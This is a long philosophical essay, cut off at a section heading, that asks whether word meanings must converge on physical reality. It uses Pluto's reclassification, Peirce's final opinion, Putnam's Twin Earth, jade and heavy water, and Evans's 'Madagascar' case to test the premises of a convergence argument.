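# Must the meanings of words converge on physical reality as language changes?

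## The claim that meaning must settle on physical reality, and what it assumes

Semantic drift is gradual change in what people use a word for, or in what it means. The English word "planet" has drifted a long way from the Greek *planētēs*, "wanderers". For most of history people applied it to bright specks that moved differently from the other stars. After the invention of the telescope, astronomers worked out that the specks circled the Sun, as the Earth does. They added Uranus in 1781, Neptune in 1846 and Pluto in 1930. In 2005 a team found Eris, an icy body slightly smaller across than Pluto but about 25 percent more massive. On 24 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which rules on such matters, voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be round, and have enough gravity to have cleared other bodies from around its orbit. Pluto failed the third test. Mann (2026) traces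 this history in *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* and finds that astronomers still disagree about what the word should cover.

Pluto's mass, orbit and ice did not change that day. Perhaps the meaning of the word changed, so that Pluto was a planet until 2006 and "planet" has meant something narrower since. Or perhaps "planet" had always referred to a certain kind of body, though nobody knew exactly which kind, and astronomers found out that Pluto had never been one. In that case, the textbooks had been wrong since 1930, and beliefs about the solar system improved without any change in what "planet" meant.

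Some people generalise this second answer to language as a whole. They argue that word meanings change but the world does not change to match them, and that people who misapply words suffer for it. They conclude that meanings, and the goals people state in words, must eventually settle on a stable physical or causal base. That conclusion needs four separate premises, none of them obvious.

### Meaning, reference and extension

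Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or property it stands for. "Pluto" refers to a particular body and "gold" to a metal. Gold is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature independently of our interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), philosophers widely take proper names, pronouns and words for natural kinds to refer, but it is implausible that all words do. The convergence claim therefore covers only part of the vocabulary and excludes words such as "if" and "hello".

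A word's extension is everything it correctly applies to. Philosophers often use "extension" and "reference" interchangeably, but with "planet" it helps to distinguish them. The word refers to a kind of body, and its extension is the collection of bodies of that kind. When astronomers found Neptune, they added to the list of known planets but not to the extension of "planet", because Neptune was already a planet before anyone saw it.

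The meaning of a word is more than the set of things it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) takes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose that every animal with a heart has kidneys and every animal with kidneys has a heart. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" then have the same extension, which means they apply to the same animals. Yet a person can be sure that every creature with a heart has a heart while having no opinion about whether it has kidneys. So two speakers could apply a word to exactly the same things and still mean something different by it. The case for convergence is strongest for reference, the part of meaning that ties a word to the world.

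The second answer about Pluto also depends on externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Nobody in 1930 had the 2006 definition in mind, so if "planet" already excluded Pluto, something other than astronomers' thoughts must have determined that. But externalism alone does not imply that meanings converge on physical reality. The outside facts might be social, such as what a community's experts say, which can change when the experts change their minds.

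### Four things that might converge

People who say that language converges on reality may be talking about beliefs about the world, the categories people sort it into, what words refer to, or the goals people state in words. Any one of these can converge without the others.

The first issue is the difference between beliefs and categories. In July 2026 astronomers reported an unusual system around a dim red star called CD-35 2722. A brown dwarf, heavier than a planet but too light to be a star, circles it about once in 5,000 years, and a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter circles the brown dwarf every 171 days. Kevin Michael Hoy, the first author of the discovery paper, polled just over 100 astronomers on what to call this world. Mann reports that 5 percent said a moon, 20 percent said a planet, and around 60 percent preferred a new word, "exosatellite". These answers differ in how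 they classify the object, and a better measurement of its mass or orbit would not obviously change anyone's answer.

People's categories can converge while the same word still refers to different things. British and American ornithologists recognise the same species of birds, but in Britain "robin" refers to a small European bird with an orange face and breast, and in America it refers to a larger American thrush.

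Agreement about reference doesn't settle anyone's goals either. An amateur astronomer who resolved in 2005 to photograph every planet could accept the IAU's later definition without complaint and still have to decide whether Pluto belongs on her list. A second amateur with the same resolution might decide the other way. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) nevertheless defends the claim about goals. It argues that any mind able to do science must be open to changes in its values, and is then free to fall into any "global attractors", values toward which minds drift from many starting points. The pressure to change comes from ontological crises, in which an agent's goal is stated in categories that its new model of the world lacks.

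Much of the appeal of the convergence claim comes from the success of science, but that success is evidence mainly about beliefs. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least roughly true of a world independent of us, so they have a reason to expect growing agreement in predictions. They need a further argument to show that the meanings of words, or people's goals, will converge too.

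### The argument in steps

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. The world corrects word use, because misapplied words lead to failed predictions and failed cooperation (the feedback premise).
2. There is one best set of categories for that correction to lead to, and it follows the causal divisions in the world (the single-target premise).
3. Correction by the world outweighs the other pressures on word use, such as habit, fashion, politeness and law (the strength premise).
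4. So, given enough time, people come to use their words in line with that one set of categories.
5. The causal structure that the use of a word tracks settles what the word refers to (the reference premise).
6. So what words refer to settles on the causal structure of the world, and the goals that people state in those words settle with it.

The feedback premise is the easiest to believe, because someone who calls a death cap an edible mushroom and eats it may die. One present-day list gives four anchors for human language: bodily experience, which ties words to what people see and handle; other speakers, who negotiate and correct usage; real consequences, which follow from misunderstandings; and intentions, since people speak to get something done. Only bodily experience and real consequences directly involve the physical world. Other speakers and shared purposes can keep a word's meaning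 stable just as well when the whole community is mistaken, so they belong at least partly among the rival pressures in step 3. One could also accept all four anchors but think that they only slow drift, and that there is no fixed meaning for a word to settle on.

Without feedback, nothing pushes a word's use toward the physical world. Its use may stay the same out of habit, or it may change. Theologians have sorted angels into seraphim and cherubim for centuries, but confusing the two has no physical consequences that would expose the mistake.

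Without the premise that there is a single target, correction still works, but it can lead different people to different meanings. Planetary scientists, for example, disagree about what counts as a planet, though neither side has a failed prediction to correct. The group that the Taipei Times (2026) calls the geophysical camp wants a body's physical properties to count toward its being a planet. Its members point to the mountains, signs of recent geological activity, and hills of water ice floating on frozen nitrogen that the New Horizons spacecraft found at Pluto in 2015. The dynamicists care more about where a body is and what surrounds it. The planetary scientist Alan Stern objects that the Earth would stop being a planet under the IAU's rule if it were moved to Pluto's position. Mike Brown, who led the team that found Eris, replies that without a rule about orbits the Moon would be a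 planet too, which Paul Byrne, on the geophysical side, is happy to accept.

In 2024 Jean-Luc Margot and two colleagues calculated from a body's mass and its distance from its star whether it could clear its orbit given enough time. Mann reports that they found a sharp gap between bodies like Mercury and Jupiter and bodies like Pluto and Eris. The dynamicists' category therefore matches a real division in nature, but the geophysical category may match another. A defender of the single-target premise could say that the best set of categories contains both, under separate names. That seems right to me as science, but it weakens the argument, because a target that includes both categories doesn't determine which of them "planet" refers to.

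The strength premise fails if pressures that don't come from the objects in the sky affect meaning more than the objects do. Hoy's team called its object an "exomoon" until colleagues objected to calling something the size of Jupiter a moon. He described "exosatellite" as a way of staying out of trouble with both sides. In 2006, worry about how many planets schoolchildren would have to memorise played a part in the definition of "planet".

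A defender can answer that such pressures cancel out over time. Suppose the world moves the use of a word by a small amount *d* in the same direction every generation, while fashion and politics move it by a typical amount *s* in random directions. After *n* generations the correction adds up to *nd*, but the random pushes add up to only about *s*√*n*. The correction overtakes them once *n* exceeds (*s*/*d*)². If *s* is ten times *d*, that takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. But rival pressures need not be random. Speakers in every generation prefer words that are short and easy to learn, and the effect of a steady preference also grows in proportion to *n*, so more time alone does not ensure that the correction overtakes it.

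Finally, suppose that the first three premises hold and everyone's use lines up with one set of categories. Whether reference lines up too depends on what fixes reference, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several accounts:

- Convention: a sentence means what it does because speakers keep up a regular link between uttering it and believing something.
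- Intentions: the meaning of an expression derives from what speakers intend to get across with it.
- Causal origin: a word stands for what people first attached it to, and later speakers inherit the link (the causal-historical theory).
- Charity: the right interpretation of a language is the one that makes most of what its speakers say true.
- Reference magnetism: other things equal, words refer to the more natural of the candidate properties.
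- Rules of use: meaning lies in the rules or regularities that govern how people use an expression.

Reference magnetism supports the convergence claim most, because it treats the naturalness of a division as itself a reason for words to refer to it. A word's causal origin also ties it to the world, but what the word was first applied to may differ from what its use tracks now. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, notes that a name's reference can change although the original naming cannot, and answers that speakers attach a name to its bearer many times. If convention fixes reference, the IAU's vote could have given "planet" a new reference as soon as enough people went along with it.

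### Forced, likely or possible

The claim is that meanings *must* converge on physical reality, so that no other outcome is possible. This is stronger than claiming that convergence is possible, or likely in the sense of more probable than not. A single word that settled on something else, however long it had faced correction, would refute the claim that convergence is forced but barely weaken the claim that it is likely. A hundred words that settled on natural kinds would suggest that convergence is likely for words of that sort, but would not show that it had to happen.

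The argument needs all four premises to hold, so small doubts about each one compound. If each premise independently has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The argument alone therefore does not make its conclusion likely, even though each premise is fairly plausible. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

### Peirce and the fated opinion

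The idea that inquiry has an endpoint owes much to *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, an article the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in January 1878. Peirce proposed clarifying an idea by considering what practical effects we conceive its object to have, because our conception of those effects is our whole conception of the object. For example, to call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce then applied this rule to reality. He wrote that the only effect of real things is to cause belief, so he had to explain how true belief differs from false belief.

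Peirce's answer starts from measurements of the speed of light. One investigator uses the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but as each perfects his method, the results move together toward "a destined centre". Peirce expected the same of all scientific research. He defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as what that opinion represents. By fate he meant only what is sure to come true and cannot be avoided.

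Peirce heavily qualified this apparent claim of forced convergence. He called it a hope that animates the followers of science. He allowed that human perversity might postpone agreement indefinitely, and even that everyone might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. The true opinion would still be the one that investigation *would* reach if people carried it far enough, so his claim doesn't predict where actual speakers will end up. Klemick notes in *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion* that Peirce later regretted having written "will" in such definitions.

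Klemick also finds two claims in Peirce that seem to conflict. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce says that real things act on our senses by regular laws, so anyone with enough experience and reasoning will reach "the one true conclusion". This is an early version of the feedback premise. In the 1878 article, being real apparently just consists in being represented in the final opinion. If the two are the same thing, it is hard to see how one could cause the other. Several commentators conclude that Peirce never held the second claim. Klemick argues that he held both, because he thought that crediting a thing with a causal power only states a regularity and explains nothing. The dispute matters because the convergence argument needs the world to have a causal influence on opinion. If agreement is part of the definition of reality, then "inquiry converges on the real" is true by definition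 wherever inquiry converges, and gives no reason to expect that it will. Peirce wrote in 1905 that a question on which opinion would never settle has no true answer.

Peirce was also writing about belief. He suggested we could say that all hard bodies are soft until something touches them, and that their hardness then increases with the pressure. He thought this would change how we use "hard" and "soft" without changing any fact, or even what the words mean. He did call the resulting arrangement of facts "exceedingly maladroit", so speakers might still be pushed toward more convenient categories. But a vocabulary can be clumsy without being false, and two communities could share Peirce's final opinion while dividing up the world differently.

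### Where each premise meets its test

"Water" is the most favourable case for the reference premise, because samples of the stuff itself seem to fix what the word refers to. "Madagascar" is a harder case because the name's reference moved. "Phlogiston" and "mass" test the single-target premise against a history in which scientists replaced their categories as their predictions improved. Exchanging what "cat" and "cherry" refer to tests whether the facts can select one interpretation at all, which the reference premise requires. "Good" and "marriage" cast doubt on the feedback premise, since it is unclear what failed prediction would correct a misuse of either word. Colour words and the record of English vocabulary test the strength premise over centuries of actual change. Experiments in which learners pass words along test it under controlled conditions, where a learner's prior (its expectations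 before seeing any data) competes with feedback. Separately trained neural networks test the single-target premise by showing whether different learners arrive at the same categories. "Diamond" and "cure cancer" test the last step of the argument, which moves from what words refer to toward the goals people state with them.

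## "Water": reference fixed by samples

In 1750 no English speaker knew that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and many educated people still thought it was an element. About fifty years later chemists knew it was a compound, and their idea of what water is had changed almost entirely. Yet it seems natural to say that people in 1750 had false beliefs about water, not that they were talking about something else. According to the causal-historical theory, this is because later speakers inherit a word's reference from the people who first attached it to something, even if they come to believe quite different things about it. The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam reached this view independently. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, started with the names of people and went on to natural kinds. Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975)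 concentrated on words such as "water" and "gold".

### Descriptions and chains of speakers

Kripke argued against the description theory of names. On that theory, a speaker associates a set of properties with a name, and the name refers to whichever one thing has most of them, with some properties counting for more than others. If no single thing does, the name refers to nothing. On this theory, a schoolchild who thinks of Cicero as "the man who denounced Catiline" refers to Cicero because Cicero did denounce Catiline.

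Kripke found cases where the description theory gives the wrong answer. Many people know only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had taken the credit. Under the description theory, these people would have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thinks it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and getting him wrong. Other speakers know too little to pick out one person by description. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, and still refer to Feynman. Defining "Gödel" as the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof doesn't help, because if everyone defined the name that way, nobody would be using it to refer to a particular man.

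In Kripke's account, someone first gives a thing its name, usually while in contact with it, as parents do with a baby. A description can also fix what a name refers to. If the astronomer Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he named it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. That description did not become the meaning of "Neptune", since Neptune would still have been Neptune if something had knocked it off course a million years earlier. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each learner must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has a causal link to the French emperor but is no longer using the name to refer to him.

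Kripke called this a better picture, not a finished theory, and he knew that a causal chain is not always enough to fix reference. The name "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use it today probably don't refer to him. The place name "Madagascar" raises the same difficulty.

### Samples and "the same liquid"

Kripke imagines a ceremony in which someone points at a pile of yellow lumps and declares that gold is the substance that almost all of them consist of. The definition says "almost all" so that it still works if a few of the lumps are iron pyrites, or fool's gold. Once the samples have fixed the reference, speakers can turn out to be wrong about nearly everything they believed about gold. Kripke supposes that an optical illusion in the mining regions had made a blue metal look yellow. If people discovered this, the newspapers would announce that gold is blue,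 not that gold does not exist. A substance can also have every feature by which people recognise gold and still be something else, as pyrites nearly does. Kripke thinks there could likewise be a "fool's water", which would have the features by which people recognise water but would not be water.

Putnam supplies the details for water. A teacher points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". She is assuming that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of the stuff that she and other speakers have called "water" before. If the glass contains gin, the assumption is false and she would withdraw the lesson. If it is true, her gesture sets a standard:

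*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the stuff that we call "water" in the actual world.

For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and share the same important physical properties. Speakers can rely on this relation without knowing which properties those are. Finding out may take any amount of scientific work, and later work may overturn the answer.

The phrase "in the actual world" makes samples from our world the standard, even when we describe other possible worlds. If the lakes of another world contained a different clear liquid that its inhabitants called "water", it would not be water by Putnam's standard, because it would differ from the stuff in our lakes. Kripke calls a term a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. He and Putnam conclude that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, although it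 took experiments to discover that it is H₂O.

### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument describes a planet called Twin Earth, which is like ours in nearly every respect, and whose people speak English. But the liquid in its oceans, rain and taps has a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, XYZ looks and tastes exactly like water, and it quenches thirst just as well. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, but after a chemical analysis they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

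Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when neither planet has a developed chemistry. Oscar, a man on Earth, has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings, the same inner monologue and the same beliefs about the liquid each calls "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word still applies only to H₂O and his counterpart's only to XYZ. Their scientific communities would take about fifty years to discover that the two men had understood the word differently. So what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the word applies to.

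On the description theory, by contrast, "water" would refer to both H₂O and XYZ, because both men think of water as a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain, and both substances fit that description. A defender of the theory can separate the two by adding "and is of the same kind as the liquid in our lakes". But then what counts as water depends on the nature of the liquid in the lakes, which is the part of Putnam's view that the convergence argument needs.

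An Englishman who reached Twin Earth in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", but a chemist who made the same trip in 1850 would not have. Putnam says that the first traveller made a mistake, and that his successors could correct it without changing the word's meaning. One could instead say that the meaning of "water" had narrowed between the two trips.

Putnam applies the same reasoning to the word "gold" over two thousand years. Suppose a piece of metal, *X*, passed every test for gold in Archimedes' time but fails modern ones. On the rival view, "gold" means whatever passes the tests of the day, so Archimedes would have been right to call *X* gold, and the word's extension has changed each time the tests improved. Putnam replies by imagining Archimedes watching us experiment on *X*. It might separate into two metals when melted, or vaporise at an unusual temperature. Archimedes would eventually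 have allowed that *X* might not be gold, because it behaved unlike the rest of his gold. This suggests that he, too, wanted the word to follow the nature of the metal rather than his own tests. But this is a guess about Archimedes, and Putnam admits that we cannot be certain how such words worked in ancient Greek.

The argument also relies on scientific realism. People who doubt that later theories describe the same things as earlier ones, only better, will see no reason to use modern chemistry to determine what Archimedes was talking about. Putnam notes that they also tend to doubt "convergence" in science. He answers that scientists could hardly communicate their results across changes of theory if their words did not keep referring to the same things.

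### Constant reference is not convergence

If Kripke and Putnam are right, the reference premise holds for at least one common word. On their view, "water" refers to a substance with a particular physical structure, and did so before anyone knew about that structure. This would greatly reassure anyone who fears that semantic drift leaves us unable to say what our ancestors were talking about.

Putnam's account gives less support to the claim that reference *converges* on physical reality. On this account, "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750 and still did in 1950. As people corrected their usage, their beliefs became more accurate, but the reference stayed the same. A community that never developed chemistry, and so never corrected anyone who called XYZ "water", would still have referred to H₂O. Failed predictions help people find out what their word already refers to but don't change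 its reference, so the feedback premise doesn't help explain why "water" refers to H₂O.

The water example also does not fit the convergence argument's version of the reference premise, which says that reference follows the causal structure that the use of a word *tracks*. In 1750, English speakers were ready to apply "water" to XYZ as well as H₂O, so their dispositions tracked the appearance that the two liquids share. The word excluded XYZ because none of it had been among their samples. Putnam says that if some of Earth's lakes had held XYZ all along, there would have been two kinds of water.

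The theory also does not imply that reference *must* be physical in the sense that the convergence claim requires. Putnam says that the liquids we call "water" might have had nothing important in common beyond their appearance, in which case anything with enough of that appearance would have been water. He adds that some diseases did turn out to be only clusters of symptoms, while others, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a single underlying cause. Kripke likewise allows that if a supposed sample of one kind proves badly mixed, speakers may declare that there are two kinds of gold, or they may drop the word. A word refers to a hidden structure only if its samples share one and speakers intend to follow it.

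Reference also depends on something that is not physical, which is speakers' reliance on one another. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he can defer to people who know the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. The experts keep "elm" linked to the right trees, and their authority is a social fact. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) concludes that older theories had left out what society and the real world contribute to reference.

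### Which kind does a sample fix?

A glass of tap water is a sample of H₂O, of liquids, of hydrogen compounds, of drinkable fluids, and of the particular mixture of water and minerals from that tap. Pointing at the glass does not settle which of these kinds is meant. If the teacher's "same as this" means "the same drinkable fluid", then XYZ is water too.

Putnam narrows the choice by having the teacher say "this *liquid*" and by requiring agreement in the important physical properties. But he grants that importance depends on people's interests. Usually a liquid's important properties are structural, meaning what it consists of and how its parts combine to produce its appearance. But "water" may mean chemically pure water in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. Putnam even allows that someone who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. If explorers found animals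 on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether they were tigers would depend on the context. Kripke similarly concedes that "gold" is as vague as the notion of "same kind", though he thinks the vagueness rarely matters in practice.

The claim that the world alone determines what "water" refers to is weaker if a sample is physically similar to other things in many ways, because something besides the sample then has to determine which similarities count. Speakers' interests might do this, and they can change. Alternatively, the word might automatically refer to the more natural kind, an idea we will test with "cat" and "cherry".

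### Heavy water and jade

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte thinks that real history often left open what a word applied to. In *Natural kinds and conceptual change*, he argues that scientists found the sentence "whales are mammals, not fish" to be vague in the language of earlier speakers, and then refined the meanings of its words so that it became true. In his view, they did not discover that it had been true all along.

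Heavy water is one of his cases. In 1931 chemists found deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms weigh about twice as much as ordinary ones. Water made with deuterium is about 11 percent denser than ordinary water and freezes at nearly 4 °C. It looks the same, but animals die if it replaces too much of the ordinary water in their bodies. Chemists call it water because they classify atoms by the charge of the nucleus, and by that standard deuterium is hydrogen. But nothing in the earlier use of "water" made nuclear charge matter more than mass or the ability to support life. The original samples do not settle the question either, because they already contained traces of the heavy form, with about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 being deuterium. If people's survival had depended on telling the two liquids apart, they might have refused to call the heavy one water, and it is hard to say what fact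 they would have got wrong.

English speakers use "jade" for two minerals that look and feel alike. Jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminium, whereas nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam treats jade as a case in which the samples were mixed, and remarks that the Chinese do not recognise a difference. LaPorte's version of the history fits Putnam's theory less well. According to Metapsychology's review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese speakers had long applied their word to nephrite when they came across jadeite. Like the travellers to Twin Earth, they faced a substance that looked familiar but had a different structure. On Putnam's theory they should have refused it the old name, but after a period of debate they extended the name to it. LaPorte thinks either choice would have refined the word's meaning and neither would have been an error.

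Gemstones with the same structure do not always share a name either. People first used "topaz" for a yellow stone, and later applied it to blue stones of basically the same composition. But they do not call blue sapphires "rubies," even though both stones are the mineral corundum.

The strength of the jade case depends on what Chinese speakers actually did, and the philosopher Ian Hacking challenged LaPorte's history in *The Contingencies of Ambiguity* (2007). Chinese has a separate name for jadeite, *feicui*. With two names, speakers could count the new stone as a sort of jade without supposing that it was the same stuff as the old one. If they did, there was no clear moment when a community encountered fool's jade and decided that it was real jade.

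Françoise Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, raises a different puzzle about "jade". Until the 1860s the word behaved in every way like a natural kind term, but today it covers two chemical kinds without distinguishing them. She argues that LaPorte's account, on which the word's everyday meaning was open-ended, does not resolve this. She concludes that, by the main principles of the Kripke–Putnam tradition, "jade" must still be a natural kind term and jade a natural kind. Her solution is to distinguish scientific natural kinds from common ones.

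Speakers seem to have discovered part of these extensions and decided the rest. A geologist who learns that a nugget is pyrites has found out that it is not gold, and no agreement among speakers could have made it gold. Earlier use had settled much less about whether heavy water counted as water or jadeite as jade, and people's choices settled the rest. A defender of convergence can point out that mineralogists now have the words "jadeite" and "nephrite", each of which matches a chemical division, so the vocabulary as a whole did come to include words for the physical kinds. But these were additions, and "jade" still covers both minerals, so a collector who learned from the new terms that a jade collection contained two minerals would have no reason to discard either.

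### Tea, tap water and words with several senses

Some critics reject the question of what "water" refers to, because they don't think words have extensions, or fixed sets of things they apply to. Vogel (2016), in *Lexical Flexibility, Natural Language, and Ontology*, calls this position internalism about meaning. Internalists hold that people refer to things by using words, but that meanings are not relations between words and publicly available things.

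The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard example in 1995. A typical cup of tea contains a higher percentage of H₂O than many samples of water from city taps and country wells. Pietroski (2023), in *One Word, Many Concepts*, adds the example of Diet Coke. If "water" simply meant H₂O with some allowance for impurities, the word should apply better to tea and Diet Coke than to some of what comes out of taps. Since it does not, Pietroski concludes that speakers can use "water" to express a concept other than H₂O.

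Pietroski's own theory is that the meaning of a word is an instruction to fetch a concept from a particular place in the mind, where several related concepts may be stored. "Window" can fetch the concept of a hole in a wall or of the pane that fills it. Someone can say that the window the builders cut was nicer than the one they fitted, meaning first a hole and then a pane. "Window" occurs only once in that sentence and has to fetch both concepts, so it can't be treated as two words that happen to sound alike. Pietroski accepts that "water" has one sense that covers only H₂O and a few impurities, and that Putnam's story brings out this sense, but he sees no reason to think it is the only one. Another might cover any natural liquid that quenches thirst, including XYZ.

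Pietroski also agrees with a careful statement of Twin Earth's conclusion, that either meanings do not determine extensions or they are not in the head. Putnam chose the second option, while Pietroski chooses the first. Putnam started from two suppositions that he acknowledged were severe simplifications, namely that a word has a fixed list of separate senses and that there is a definite set of things of which "tree" is true.

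The tea example is less damaging than it appears. When we say that tea is mostly water, we use "water" to mean H₂O. We may call the whole cup "tea" rather than "water" only because "tea" is more informative, just as we call something a cake rather than flour and eggs. Tap water has no such alternative name, so we call it "water". This explanation defends the chemical sense of "water", but it doesn't show that speakers always use that sense.

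Pietroski's badger case is harder to answer this way. The fifteen species that English speakers call badgers do not form one branch of the family tree. European badgers are more closely related to wolverines and martens than to American badgers. A child who learns "badger" from a few animals has samples, and biologists have investigated those animals thoroughly, but no single biological kind contains all badgers and nothing else.

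If the internalists are right, the reference premise is mistaken whether or not meanings converge, because it attributes reference to *words* themselves. Its defender would have to restate it for particular uses of words, such as a chemist's use of "water" in a laboratory report. The restated premise is easier to believe but covers much less, since a goal stated using "water" might then concern H₂O or merely something to drink, depending on the use.

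### How ordinary speakers judge

Putnam recognised that his theory depends on facts about what speakers intend, and he thought these facts were beyond serious doubt for present-day English. He described the sense of "lemon" that applies to anything with a lemon's outward features as "extremely deviant". Psychologists and philosophers have since tested such claims by asking people.

Barbara Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H₂O*, had people estimate the proportion of H₂O in liquids that English speakers call "water" and in liquids that they do not. The estimates for the two groups overlapped. For instance, people thought tea had a higher proportion of H₂O than swamp water, although only swamp water has "water" in its name. To explain which liquids get the name, Malt also had to consider where a liquid comes from, where people find it and what they use it for. Chomsky's point therefore holds for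 people's beliefs about the liquids as well as for the liquids themselves. But the study cannot show whether people would accept XYZ as water, because all the participants were thinking about mixtures that contain H₂O.

Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020) put the question more directly in *Water Is and Is Not H₂O*. In four experiments, they asked people about cases like Twin Earth, where a liquid has all the familiar features of water but a different underlying composition. People tended to agree both that there was a sense in which the liquid was water and that there was a sense in which it was not. The researchers concluded that people have two criteria for belonging to a natural kind, one concerned with deeper causal properties and the other with observable ones. These results suggest that the superficial sense of "water" is not deviant.

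*Reports from Twin Earth* (Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä, 2021) describes three experiments in which both appearance and underlying nature affected how people classified new samples. The more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing people were to apply the word to it. These results fit badly with the description theory, because hidden structure made a difference, and with Putnam's theory, because hidden structure was not decisive and the word had no sharp boundary.

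A defender of the causal-historical theory can answer that these experiments measure people's judgments, not what their words refer to. According to the theory, everyone in 1750 would have misjudged XYZ. But the traveller of 1750 was wrong because he did not know what XYZ was made of. The people in these experiments knew the liquid had a different composition, and many still thought it was water in some sense. If speakers' intentions decide which similarity to the samples counts, as Putnam's account requires, these answers are difficult to dismiss as mistakes.

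## "Madagascar": words whose reference has moved

On the causal-historical theory, "water" kept its reference while people's beliefs about water changed, because each speaker meant to use the word as earlier speakers had. In 1973 the British philosopher Gareth Evans objected that a name can change its reference even when every speaker means to preserve it. His best-known example was "Madagascar", which he took from Isaac Taylor's 1898 book on place names. According to Taylor, a form of the name once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors, and Europeans ended up using the name for the great island off the east coast, which it still refers to today, though nobody decided to rename anything.

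### How the name moved

Polo in fact never saw the island, and neither had anyone he talked to (Michaelson 2022, *The Vagaries of Reference*). His *Travels* gave European readers the name and the belief that Madagascar was an island, so mapmakers drew a large island off East Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". In about 1500 the wind blew the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course to the real island, which he and his crew called Saint Lawrence. Europeans started calling it Madagascar only some time later. John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth.

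Polo had no particular island in mind, so Kripke overstated his role when he once summarised the case by saying that Polo applied the name to an island in the mistaken belief that he was following native usage. But Evans's objection still holds, because Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, the mapmakers meant to use it as Polo did, and later sailors meant to use it as the mapmakers did.

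### Why an unbroken chain is not enough

Evans turned Kripke's picture into an explicit theory so that he could test it. On his version, which Noonan quotes in *The Problem of Reference Change*, a name refers to whatever first received it as long as every speaker in the chain intended to preserve its reference. The chain for "Madagascar" meets this condition and leads back to the mainland, so the theory gives the wrong answer. In a simpler case from Evans, two mothers name their babies, and then someone accidentally swaps the babies. People who later know one of them as Jack are talking about the man they know, even though the name was first given to the other baby.

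A speaker can intend to use a name as earlier speakers did and fail without anyone noticing. Requiring each speaker's intention to succeed would repair the theory, but the philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that it would also make the theory empty, reducing it to the claim that a name keeps its reference as long as each speaker succeeds in keeping it.

Evans thought that the process that gives a word its meaning has to continue for the word to keep that meaning. The mistake, in his view, was to suppose that a different process preserves it. If circumstances change, the same process that gave the word its meaning can give it a new one.

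"Madagascar" changed its reference, but "Gödel", in Kripke's story of the stolen proof, did not. Burgess explains the difference by distinguishing *de re* beliefs and intentions, which concern a particular thing, from *de dicto* ones, which concern whatever fits a description. People who credit Gödel with Schmidt's proof have never had Schmidt himself in mind; their beliefs involve him only as whoever found the proof. Sailors anchored off Madagascar, however, had that particular island in mind when they used its name.

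### Three replies

Kripke answered with an example. Someone sees a man raking leaves, takes him for Smith and says "Smith is raking leaves", but the man is Jones. The name still refers to Smith, and the speaker would withdraw the remark on learning the truth. Yet the speaker also intends, on this occasion, to talk about the man with the rake. Noonan reports Kripke's suggestion that this kind of intention can become habitual in a whole community. Once people who say "Madagascar" mainly intend to talk about the island, that intention overrides the older one, and we can no longer legitimately trace the chain back past the change. Kripke thought such changes were exceptions, because people who use a name for different things will misunderstand each other and so have a strong reason to keep its reference fixed. He admitted that his answer was vague.

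Evans's own answer was that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. The source is whatever caused people to have the information, even if the information is false. Suppose an impostor took over Napoleon's name and role just before Waterloo. Most of what historians believe about "Napoleon" would still come from the original man, so the name would refer to him, and historians would be wrong about who lost that battle. The name would refer to the impostor if he had taken over when Napoleon was an unknown young officer, because most of the information would then come from him, and historians would instead be wrong about the general's youth. Noonan concludes, however, that Evans has not shown how someone who rejects the description theory can explain reference change.

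Devitt's reply keeps more of the causal-historical theory. He argues that speakers attach a name to its bearer many times. The first naming is a *grounding*, and so is each later use of the name for something the speaker is perceiving. When sailors look at the island and say "Madagascar", they attach the name to something new, and if enough people do this, the reference eventually changes.

### Counting the groundings

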